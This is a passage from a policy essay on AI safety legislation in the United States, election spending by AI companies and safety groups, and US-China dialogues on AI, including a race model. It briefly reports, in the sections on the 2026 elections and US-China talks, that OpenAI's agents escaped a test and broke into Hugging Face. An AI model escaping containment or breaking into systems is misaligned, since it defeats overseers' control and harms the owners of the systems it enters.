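The argument is weaker for some rules than for others. Publishing a safety plan takes a large company little time, and a state law covers any firm that sells in the state, including a Chinese one. China also regulates AI. *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (ynet, 2026) describes tight central supervision of algorithms and content there, alongside an aggressive drive to build data centres. Those rules mostly protect the Communist Party from embarrassment, so they are weak evidence about the cost of safety testing, but they do mean that China is not an unregulated rival.

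### California's two bills

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers over a disaster. The lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill.

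OpenAI opposed the bill that August, writing that Congress should handle legislation with such consequences for national security and competitiveness. Wiener answered that Congress had failed to act, and that leaving California would not exempt a company that still wanted customers there. He also quoted two former defence officials who thought the bill would make the country safer, including Jack Shanahan, who had led the Pentagon's AI centre.

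Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The industry's importance to the state probably mattered more to him than competition with China.

Newsom also asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on their report. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, and compared AI to the space race, which it said the United States could have lost under heavy regulation. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It omits the vetoed bill's audits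 and shutdown requirement, and limits fines to $1 million per violation.

Wiener therefore got a law passed by dropping most of the provisions the industry had feared. Still, without him and the groups that backed him, California probably would not have passed a law on catastrophic AI risk in 2025, because no accident had yet forced its legislators to address the subject.

### New York's RAISE Act

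New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, wanted to stop companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion of damage. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, said the bill would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Bores replied that the bill's duties were light and no company would leave the country's third-largest state economy to avoid them.

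On 12 December Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was gutting the bill, and later that month she signed a version close to California's law. She removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois later also copied the California law.

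### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the federal budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, said the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, not by adopting European-style rules. State attorneys general, Republican governors and child-safety campaigners fought the ban, and few of them talked about human extinction. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a compromise with Cruz but then abandoned it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

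Less than 24 hours before the reversal, the editor of Transformer, which published *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, had written that the AI safety movement kept losing every major policy fight. The speed of the reversal suggests that the movement owed its victory largely to allies with other concerns, such as Blackburn, who was concerned about children's safety online and about musicians whose voices AI could copy.

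President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and complained that state rules were holding American companies back. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

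The White House also opposed bills from its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill much like California's law but with a child protection plan added. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there after passing a House committee without dissent. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That June, he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a new proposal to freeze some state laws for three years.

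That proposal was part of a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They split up the draft and in July introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would make the largest developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. In exchange, it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte used the language of the race to support regulation, promising that the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

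On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published a revision that would allow state laws stronger than the federal rules. The industry had wanted the federal rules to limit how strong state laws could be.

### Fellows, letters and polls

Advocates of safety law began building influence in Washington well before these votes. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the policy fellows whom the Horizon Institute places in government. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the programme. Critics cited in the article feared that the fellows were drawing officials' attention to remote catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to Open Philanthropy, from smaller competitors.

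Horizon replied that its fellows served their host offices and that it did not tell them what to recommend. That may well be true, but donors, including companies, can influence policy just by choosing which kind of expertise to pay for. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others were helping to fund AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association.

Politico also found that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped write parts of President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the same threshold appears in SB 53, the Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act. Legislators evidently adopt technical details from whoever has worked them out, even when they ignore the rest of the advice.

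Open letters produced more attention than policy. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company paused. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made the subject respectable in Congress but also gave opponents a reason to suspect the signatories' motives.

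Most voters had presumably never heard of California's SB 1047, and their answers to pollsters depended heavily on how the question was worded. A poll commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, which backed the bill, found 77 per cent in favour, while one commissioned by the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28 per cent.

### Election money

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had warned politicians against opposing the industry by spending more than $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown. Leading the Future's supporters believe that regulation "helps China", in the words of *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), and they want one federal law to replace the states' rules. The network says it raised $125 million in the second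 half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, founded a rival network, Public First, a few months later. Its advocacy group, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, and the company's gifts to the network totaled about $40 million by November, according to ynet. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own, and that the company stipulated that its money must not go to elections. This stipulation limits election spending less than it seems to, because when Anthropic pays for the network's policy work, the network can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

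Meta preferred state politics, where most of the bills were. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million through groups supporting Republicans in some states and Democrats in others.

The companies also lobbied directly. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, counts $7.5 million in spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than a year before. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists $2.15 million from Nvidia, $2.11 million from Anthropic and $1.53 million from OpenAI, which add up to only $5.79 million, and attributes the gap to accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

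| Money | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million | Raised, July to December 2025 | HR NEWS |
| Meta's election groups | $65 million | Planned, as of February 2026 | The New York Times |
| Anthropic's gifts to the Public First network | About $40 million | Given by November 2026 | ynet |
| Super PACs on the industry's side | $27.9 million | Spent on federal candidates by 6 November 2026 | Gage |
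| Super PACs for regulation | $44.4 million | Spent on federal candidates by 6 November 2026 | Gage |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | $7.5 million | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | POGO |
| Meta | $5.9 million | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | Gold |

Some super PAC money supported AI regulation, contrary to the claim of an advocate quoted by POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. But the super PAC figures make the industry's opponents look relatively better funded than they were, because they leave out gifts that were not specifically about AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million during the election cycle, mainly to Republicans.

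Unspent money can also influence candidates. Leading the Future still had more than $31 million in mid-2026, and a candidate who saw that reserve might decide to say nothing about AI. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor, said in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) that he began giving to candidates open to regulation because he feared this kind of silence.

### The Bores primary

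Leading the Future set out to make an example of Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in a safely Democratic part of Manhattan. When the group announced its campaign against him in November 2025, its leaders said that laws like his would let China win the race for AI. But its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which sells software to the military and immigration authorities, evidently because the group did not expect Democratic voters to care much about Chinese AI.

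On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, with 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39 when most votes had been counted. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him and that safety groups spent more than $19 million supporting him, including $13 million from a Public First super PAC.

Outside spending on the two sides was nearly equal, because Lasher also had at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The result therefore does not prove that safety money failed despite a large advantage. Bloomberg's money had little to do with AI. The retiring congressman and the governor also supported Lasher. Bettors gave Bores only a 10 per cent chance when Leading the Future entered the race, and 31 per cent by the day before the vote. The group's attacks brought him national publicity and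 many of his donors, so they may have helped him as much as they hurt him.

The industry did not gain an ally in Lasher, who supported a national moratorium on building data centres and promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either AI company. Other politicians could still conclude that sponsoring a safety bill brings $8 million of attacks, but also $19 million of help.

### Anthropic on both sides

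Anthropic funds much of the campaign for regulation while competing to build the systems that the campaign warns about. It also has links to the donors who funded the field. Curi notes that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

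In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He said it was frightening people in order to burden its smaller competitors. Amodei answered that SB 53 exempted small companies. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that Sacks was still warning about capture by the leading AI companies the day after the 2026 elections.

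Most of the charge fails because the law exempts smaller companies. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million, but the law does not apply to that start-up. The smallest company covered would pay at most 1 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic could still gain from the law if it already does what the rules require and its large rivals do not, but a good safety law would also favour companies that already met its requirements.

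Critics gained better evidence on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises its terms. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other official could suspend a model's development or use. The bill would also override some state laws.

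Anthropic had a direct interest in such limits, because in June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the bill "reads like Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused the company of using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to get state laws overridden in exchange for little. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act but better than anything the other leading developers had proposed. He could also see why someone who took safety seriously might not trust this president with emergency powers over AI companies.

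*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, as saying that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out some newer ideas. He conceded one point, though only after the leak, by promising to rewrite the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended using a court to block models.

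A month later the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. Some signatories want AI development to go faster. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, but his conflict of interest does not make the criticism wrong.

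Anthropic's general defence is that officials in Washington listen to a leading company in a way they don't listen to outsiders, and that stopping alone would leave AI development to less careful companies. The second argument is the China argument applied to companies. In both cases, someone who fears a technology builds it faster because a rival might build it carelessly. The defence would be more convincing if Anthropic used its position to seek rules that would slow everyone, including itself. In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, but the bill his lobbyists were circulating that month contained no measures to bring that about.

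### The elections of November 2026

By election day both large networks had nearly stopped competing. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. OpenAI's Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because his own employees had revolted. Voters had turned against data centres, and candidates had become wary of the industry's help.

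The Democrats won by a landslide, holding at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. A super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help a Republican senator keep her seat in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, but she lost. Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Wiener won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored Colorado's AI law.

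The safety groups' record looks more impressive than it is, because a landslide of this size would have beaten many of the same candidates anyway. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That figure probably overstates the issues' effect, since voters can name many major factors and were also worried about electricity bills. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

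Analysts disagree about what Congress will do with its new majority. Hashim expects a law in the first months of 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and official approval for the most powerful models. He argues that the Democrats need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and that Trump might sign. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts hearings, subpoenas and many bills, and says Congress is unlikely to override state law broadly. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that vetoes and disagreements among Democrats could keep many proposals from becoming law before the 2028 elections.

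The veto makes Hashim's forecast look optimistic. Overriding it takes two thirds of each house, so the Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces", and in September he preferred a voluntary accord with six companies, which he called "morally binding". A modest law on audits and incident reports seems more likely than a system of official approval, unless another serious accident changes Trump's mind. Even after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the FRONTIER Act did not reach a vote before the elections.

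The elections helped the advocates mainly by leaving little chance of a federal law that would wipe out the state rules. Safety groups deserve only a small part of the credit, because the landslide had other causes and the Senate had rejected the ten-year ban before their super PACs existed.

### Does domestic law affect the race between states?

One view is that American AI safety laws hardly affect the race between states. The laws enacted so far mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, and a company can do both while training its next model at full speed. They don't limit the Chinese government or the American military. On this view, the industry's warnings about safety laws and their supporters' claims of benefit are both exaggerated.

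Even mandatory testing might reduce the American lead only slightly. Suppose a rule holds back every finished model for two weeks, and a company releases three models a year. If the company trains its next model while it waits, the delays do not accumulate. After three years and nine models, it is still only two weeks behind where it would have been, rather than 18. Delays from a limit on training itself would accumulate, because each one would push back the next model.

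The other answer is that a country needs domestic law before it can credibly promise a rival that it will restrain itself. The American government owned the nuclear test sites, so a president could stop testing by order, but private companies train the leading AI models, and a president who promised China a slowdown would need legal power to impose one on them. Inspectors, incident reports and a right to halt a model would help carry out such a promise. The Institute for Law & AI wants governments to build such institutions and legal authority early, while avoiding heavy rules, so that they can respond if the danger grows.

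The second answer seems right about laws not yet enacted. SB 53 gives the public some information but does not let any official stop anything. Anthropic's leaked bill would have made a negotiated slowdown harder, because a judge could have halted a model only over an imminent disaster, not to keep a promise to China.

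## Expert dialogues on AI between the United States and China

Domestic law could make an American promise of restraint believable, but someone also has to find out what China would promise in return. Small groups of American and Chinese experts have explored this question in unofficial talks on AI since 2019. The two governments held one round of official talks in 2024, let them lapse in 2025 and resumed them in 2026.

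### Who talks, and who pays

The oldest of the main dialogues deals with military AI. The Brookings Institution runs it with a centre for security studies that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, founded at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Specialists in national security technology attend and draft recommendations for reducing the risks. In 2024 they published agreed definitions of some AI terms, which negotiators working in two languages need.

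The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, have brought together computer scientists including Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or greatly help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. That September in Venice, scientists from the United States, China, Britain, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere called for national AI safety authorities and for governments to prepare together for AI emergencies.

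INHR, a small organisation in Geneva, works with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which has close ties to the Chinese government. In May 2024, INHR brought American, Chinese and other experts to Thailand to discuss how AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* lists grants of $100,000 for the Brookings dialogue and €115,000 for INHR's, roughly $225,000 in total. Open Philanthropy spent about 240 times as much to set up CSET, the research centre at Georgetown. Founders Pledge also recommended FAR.AI, the non-profit that houses the scientists' dialogues, but did not specify an amount.

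Founders Pledge expects these talks to serve several purposes. Experts can tell each other how far AI has advanced in their countries, suggest methods of verification, such as monitoring supply chains, and report back to their governments. They can work out methods of testing AI systems together. Officials can later hire the experts or call them in a crisis. The talks can also continue when a change of leadership ends official ones. Founders Pledge cites the Pugwash conferences as a precedent and credits them with leading to two arms control treaties, though the surviving records do not support so strong a claim.

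Founders Pledge also lists three risks. Participants may lie or spy, or a government may arrest them on false charges, so organisers usually meet in third countries, brief people beforehand and ask for evidence. News of a rival's progress might speed up the race. A slower race might delay technologies that would make war less destructive. Founders Pledge thinks the benefits outweigh all three risks, but it has doubts about who is invited. It saw few dialogues that represented the American right, even though the most important arms control treaties have mostly passed under Republican presidents. This lack of representation became more serious when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

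### What the governments did

Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first talks devoted to AI. Tarun Chhabra, formerly of CSET, co-led the American delegation. The Americans complained that China misused AI, and the Chinese complained about American export controls. In November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts from the Chinese side how the second round of talks never reached the agenda after Trump took office.

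Xi was still interested in cooperating on AI. When he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, he listed it among the subjects on which the two countries could work together, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025).

The two presidents met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covered Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but did not mention AI. Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to start official talks on it. The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had already promised a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Such a protocol, aimed at terrorists and criminals, is easier to agree on than a rule that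 binds the two governments.

On 20 September Bessent discussed AI in New York with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks. Later that week Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel to warn each other about AI incidents, according to the White House account quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The new US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue is not limited to systems far beyond human ability, because the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".

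Trump made clear that he had not agreed to slow down. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open up American AI to China while America led by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. The committee is a non-profit that runs its own unofficial dialogues. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the speech.

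Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let it be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked more generally for AI to remain under human control. Nobody has said what counts as a "major" action, and in the same week American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. Bessent also insisted in the interview that "we must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

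The incident channel is the most useful result so far, because a government that sees an AI system attacking its networks needs to know whether the other government sent it. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of talks was due on 27 November. Bessent has suggested that later rounds could cover AI agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons held by non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

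### Whether the experts influenced the governments

The idea behind the Lima understanding came from US officials. In October 2022 the Pentagon published a commitment to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American arms control official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Experts may have helped Chinese officials accept the idea, since participants in the Brookings dialogue had been discussing military AI for five years by then. But Founders Pledge does not credit the dialogues it funded with this or any other official position on AI.

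The incident channel looks similar to the joint emergency preparation that the scientists proposed in Venice. This is weak evidence that the scientists influenced it, because diplomats could easily have taken the idea from the crisis hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963.

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because hackers could have exploited it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thinks this at least partly drove officials' interest in AI talks before the May summit. Chinese officials first treated Mythos as hype, or as a pretext for denying them access, but later began to worry that American firms would keep such tools to themselves and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems exposed.

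It is easier to document that private experts met officials than that they influenced them. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed AI with two private Americans, the columnist Thomas Friedman and John Thornton, after whom Brookings's China centre is named. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang asked for common rules and for AI to stay under human control. But Xi had said much the same in Washington a month earlier, so Wang was using the visitors to convey a position his government had already settled on.

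Participants in these dialogues report to their governments in private, so the lack of a public record of influence is only weak evidence that the dialogues had none. Historians still disagree about what Soviet scientists told their leaders in the 1960s. The dialogues continued after the change of US president, as Founders Pledge had hoped, and the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025 while official talks were suspended. But when the governments resumed talks, they chose the treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for trade to lead them, whereas the dialogues had built ties mostly with computer scientists and security specialists. The dialogues seem unlikely to have caused the restart, but they may have more effect on the details if officials who are new to the subject ask for help.

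### Who gains from competition in China

Lee divides the Chinese officials who deal with AI into "security hawks", who want the country to make its own chips, and "development boosters", who want its firms to have the best chips available. Both camps want China to advance quickly.

Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC gain customers whenever relations with Washington get worse. According to the Fudan account, Chinese companies supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025. Alibaba, Tencent and other firms that build AI models are natural supporters of trade, because calmer relations would let them buy more chips from Nvidia. But they would use those chips to build faster, which makes them poor allies for anyone who wants a slowdown.

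The Chinese armed forces have the clearest reason to resist limits on military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than an enemy.

The commerce ministry has gained a role because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, and it will presumably want concessions on chips in return for progress on safety. The Fudan account calls chip sales the most "readily verifiable test" of whether each side is sincere about the dialogue. But the Board of Trade that the two presidents set up in May appears to leave out advanced chips and AI, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Washington's limits on chip rentals came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so a Chinese official who argued for restraint that week would have struggled to explain what China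 was getting in return.

Chinese scientists cannot campaign against their government's policy as American physicists did against missile defence, so they depend on being invited to advise it. The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, regularly listens to lectures by academics. The computer scientist Gao Wen spoke to it about AI in 2018, as did Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher from Xi'an, in April 2025. Xi wrote a personal letter to Andrew Yao in June 2024. People of this standing take part in the unofficial dialogues, much as senior Soviet academicians went to Pugwash.

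There are some signs that concern about AI safety has reached China's top leaders. In July 2024, four months after the scientists' meeting in Beijing, the party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. At the 2025 lecture, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks, but he also stressed self-reliance in chips and software. The party also had its own reasons to want control over a technology that produces text for hundreds of millions of people. Scientists' access to leaders can also work against restraint, as it did when Ovchinnikov asked Brezhnev for germ weapons.

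### Does more information calm a race?

In response to the worry that talks might speed up the race, Founders Pledge argues that more exchange of information is generally better than less. A government that does not know how advanced its rival is will prepare for the worst, so reducing that uncertainty should calm it. This fits the missile gap, but it does not always hold in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

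In their model each of two states starts with a capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, so a state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner puts the technology to use and avoids a disaster with probability *s*. The first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. Suppose the two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, which gives it a lead of 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 55 per cent if *m* is 2, to 65 per cent if *m* is 6, and to 88 per cent if *m* is 20. Cutting corners is hardly worth the danger in the first case and very tempting in the last.

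Emery-Xu and colleagues then compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. In their main simulation, which assumes strong hostility, public information makes a disaster less likely when *m* is below 6 and more likely when it is above 6. States that learn they are level rush more, while states that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to rush. The first effect is larger once a small lead matters enough.

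In the extreme case, the better performer is certain to win. If both capabilities are also public, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity of 0 means that a state does not mind losing, and enmity of 1 means that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. With enmity at 0.9, a leader who is 0.9 ahead takes no risk, one who is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and one who is only 0.09 ahead accepts 90 per cent. If better relations halved the enmity to 0.45, the leader with a lead of 0.45 would also take no risk, the same result as doubling its lead.

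The paper's historical example of harmful publicity is Sputnik. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch showed everyone that the two countries were close. He then sped it up, and the United States had a satellite in orbit within four months. The example shows haste but no accident, so it illustrates the model without really testing it.

AI may well be on the dangerous side of the line. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when researchers know which steps lead to success, and in 2023 they could cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Developers now know much better what they will gain from more computing power. The gap between the two countries may also be small. Trump puts it at a year or more, but the Fudan account quotes the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that the leading Chinese models were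 "only a matter of months behind". If experts convinced both governments that the gap was that small, they could make the race worse. Trump's remark after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins" points to another danger, because it suggests that losing would do great harm. In the model, the more losing would hurt, the higher the enmity between the states. Higher enmity never makes a race safer and usually makes it more dangerous, whatever the states know about each other.

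None of this is a reason to end the dialogues. Anyone can already compare published American and Chinese AI models, so expert meetings teach governments little about who is ahead. They can teach them a good deal about how to test AI models or what went wrong in an accident, which helps a state to be careful without revealing that it is behind. The model of the race also leaves out agreements. If two governments wanted to limit AI together, each would need information about the other's compliance. Organisers should probably be wary of sessions that rank the two countries' capabilities, unless the purpose is to work out how to verify a limit.

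### Drexel's objection, and the case for persisting

In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), written for the Washington security think tank CNAS, Bill Drexel accepts that AI could cause catastrophes but thinks that the American focus on them in diplomacy has been counterproductive. Many developing countries suspect that talk of human extinction is an excuse to keep a useful technology from them, much as countries without nuclear weapons once suspected the motives of the nuclear powers. By encouraging this suspicion and describing AI more optimistically, China wins influence for its own approach, which Drexel considers less safe. He thinks that China's poor safety culture is probably the greatest source of danger, so persuading other countries to adopt American AI may do more good than a limited agreement with Beijing. He also warns that if an uncooperative China nearly matched the United States,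 the two would enter a race to the bottom, and he wants the United States to extend its lead as far as possible.

The model supports his last point only if the leader uses its lead to be careful, and Trump has ruled out slowing down. Drexel's complaint about developing countries seems right, and China still says that the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). But his complaint is about speeches and summits, and hardly applies to a closed meeting of scientists. Drexel himself advises the United States to continue its diplomacy on AI safety more discreetly. Of the four subjects he examines, he rates catastrophic risk the most promising for cooperation with China, although he calls the potential only "medium-low".

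Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, disagrees with those who see Mythos as a reason to tighten export controls. He argues for crisis channels and joint guardrails, and thinks Washington should at least consider helping China use such models defensively, because leaving a major power's infrastructure open to attack endangers others too. Congress would be hard to persuade, since members of both parties want stricter limits on what China can buy. Someone would also have to work out which defensive tools are safe to share, and unofficial experts could do that without committing either government.

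The dialogues cost so little that even a small chance of helping with questions like that one justifies them. Their organisers could improve the odds by inviting more Republicans and more people who know the trade officials now running the talks. The governments face a harder task than the organisers. The two countries had no channel for reporting incidents to each other when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The next time something similar happens, an American official will have to decide whether to tell Beijing about an accident at a leading American laboratory.

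## What experiments and statistical studies say about influencing governments

Historians rely mostly on dates, documents and guesswork to estimate what would have happened without the dialogues, petitions and briefings described so far. Political scientists have tried to measure influence more directly, by following many lobbying campaigns at once or randomly choosing which officials hear a message. Their methods are better, but they have mostly studied decisions that are much easier to influence than whether to build a weapon.

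### Why case histories cannot settle the question

Suppose 40 groups each campaign against a different weapon and have no effect, but governments drop ten of the weapons for other reasons. Ten groups would get what they asked for, and historians would have ten apparent victories to study, while few people would write about the other 30 campaigns.

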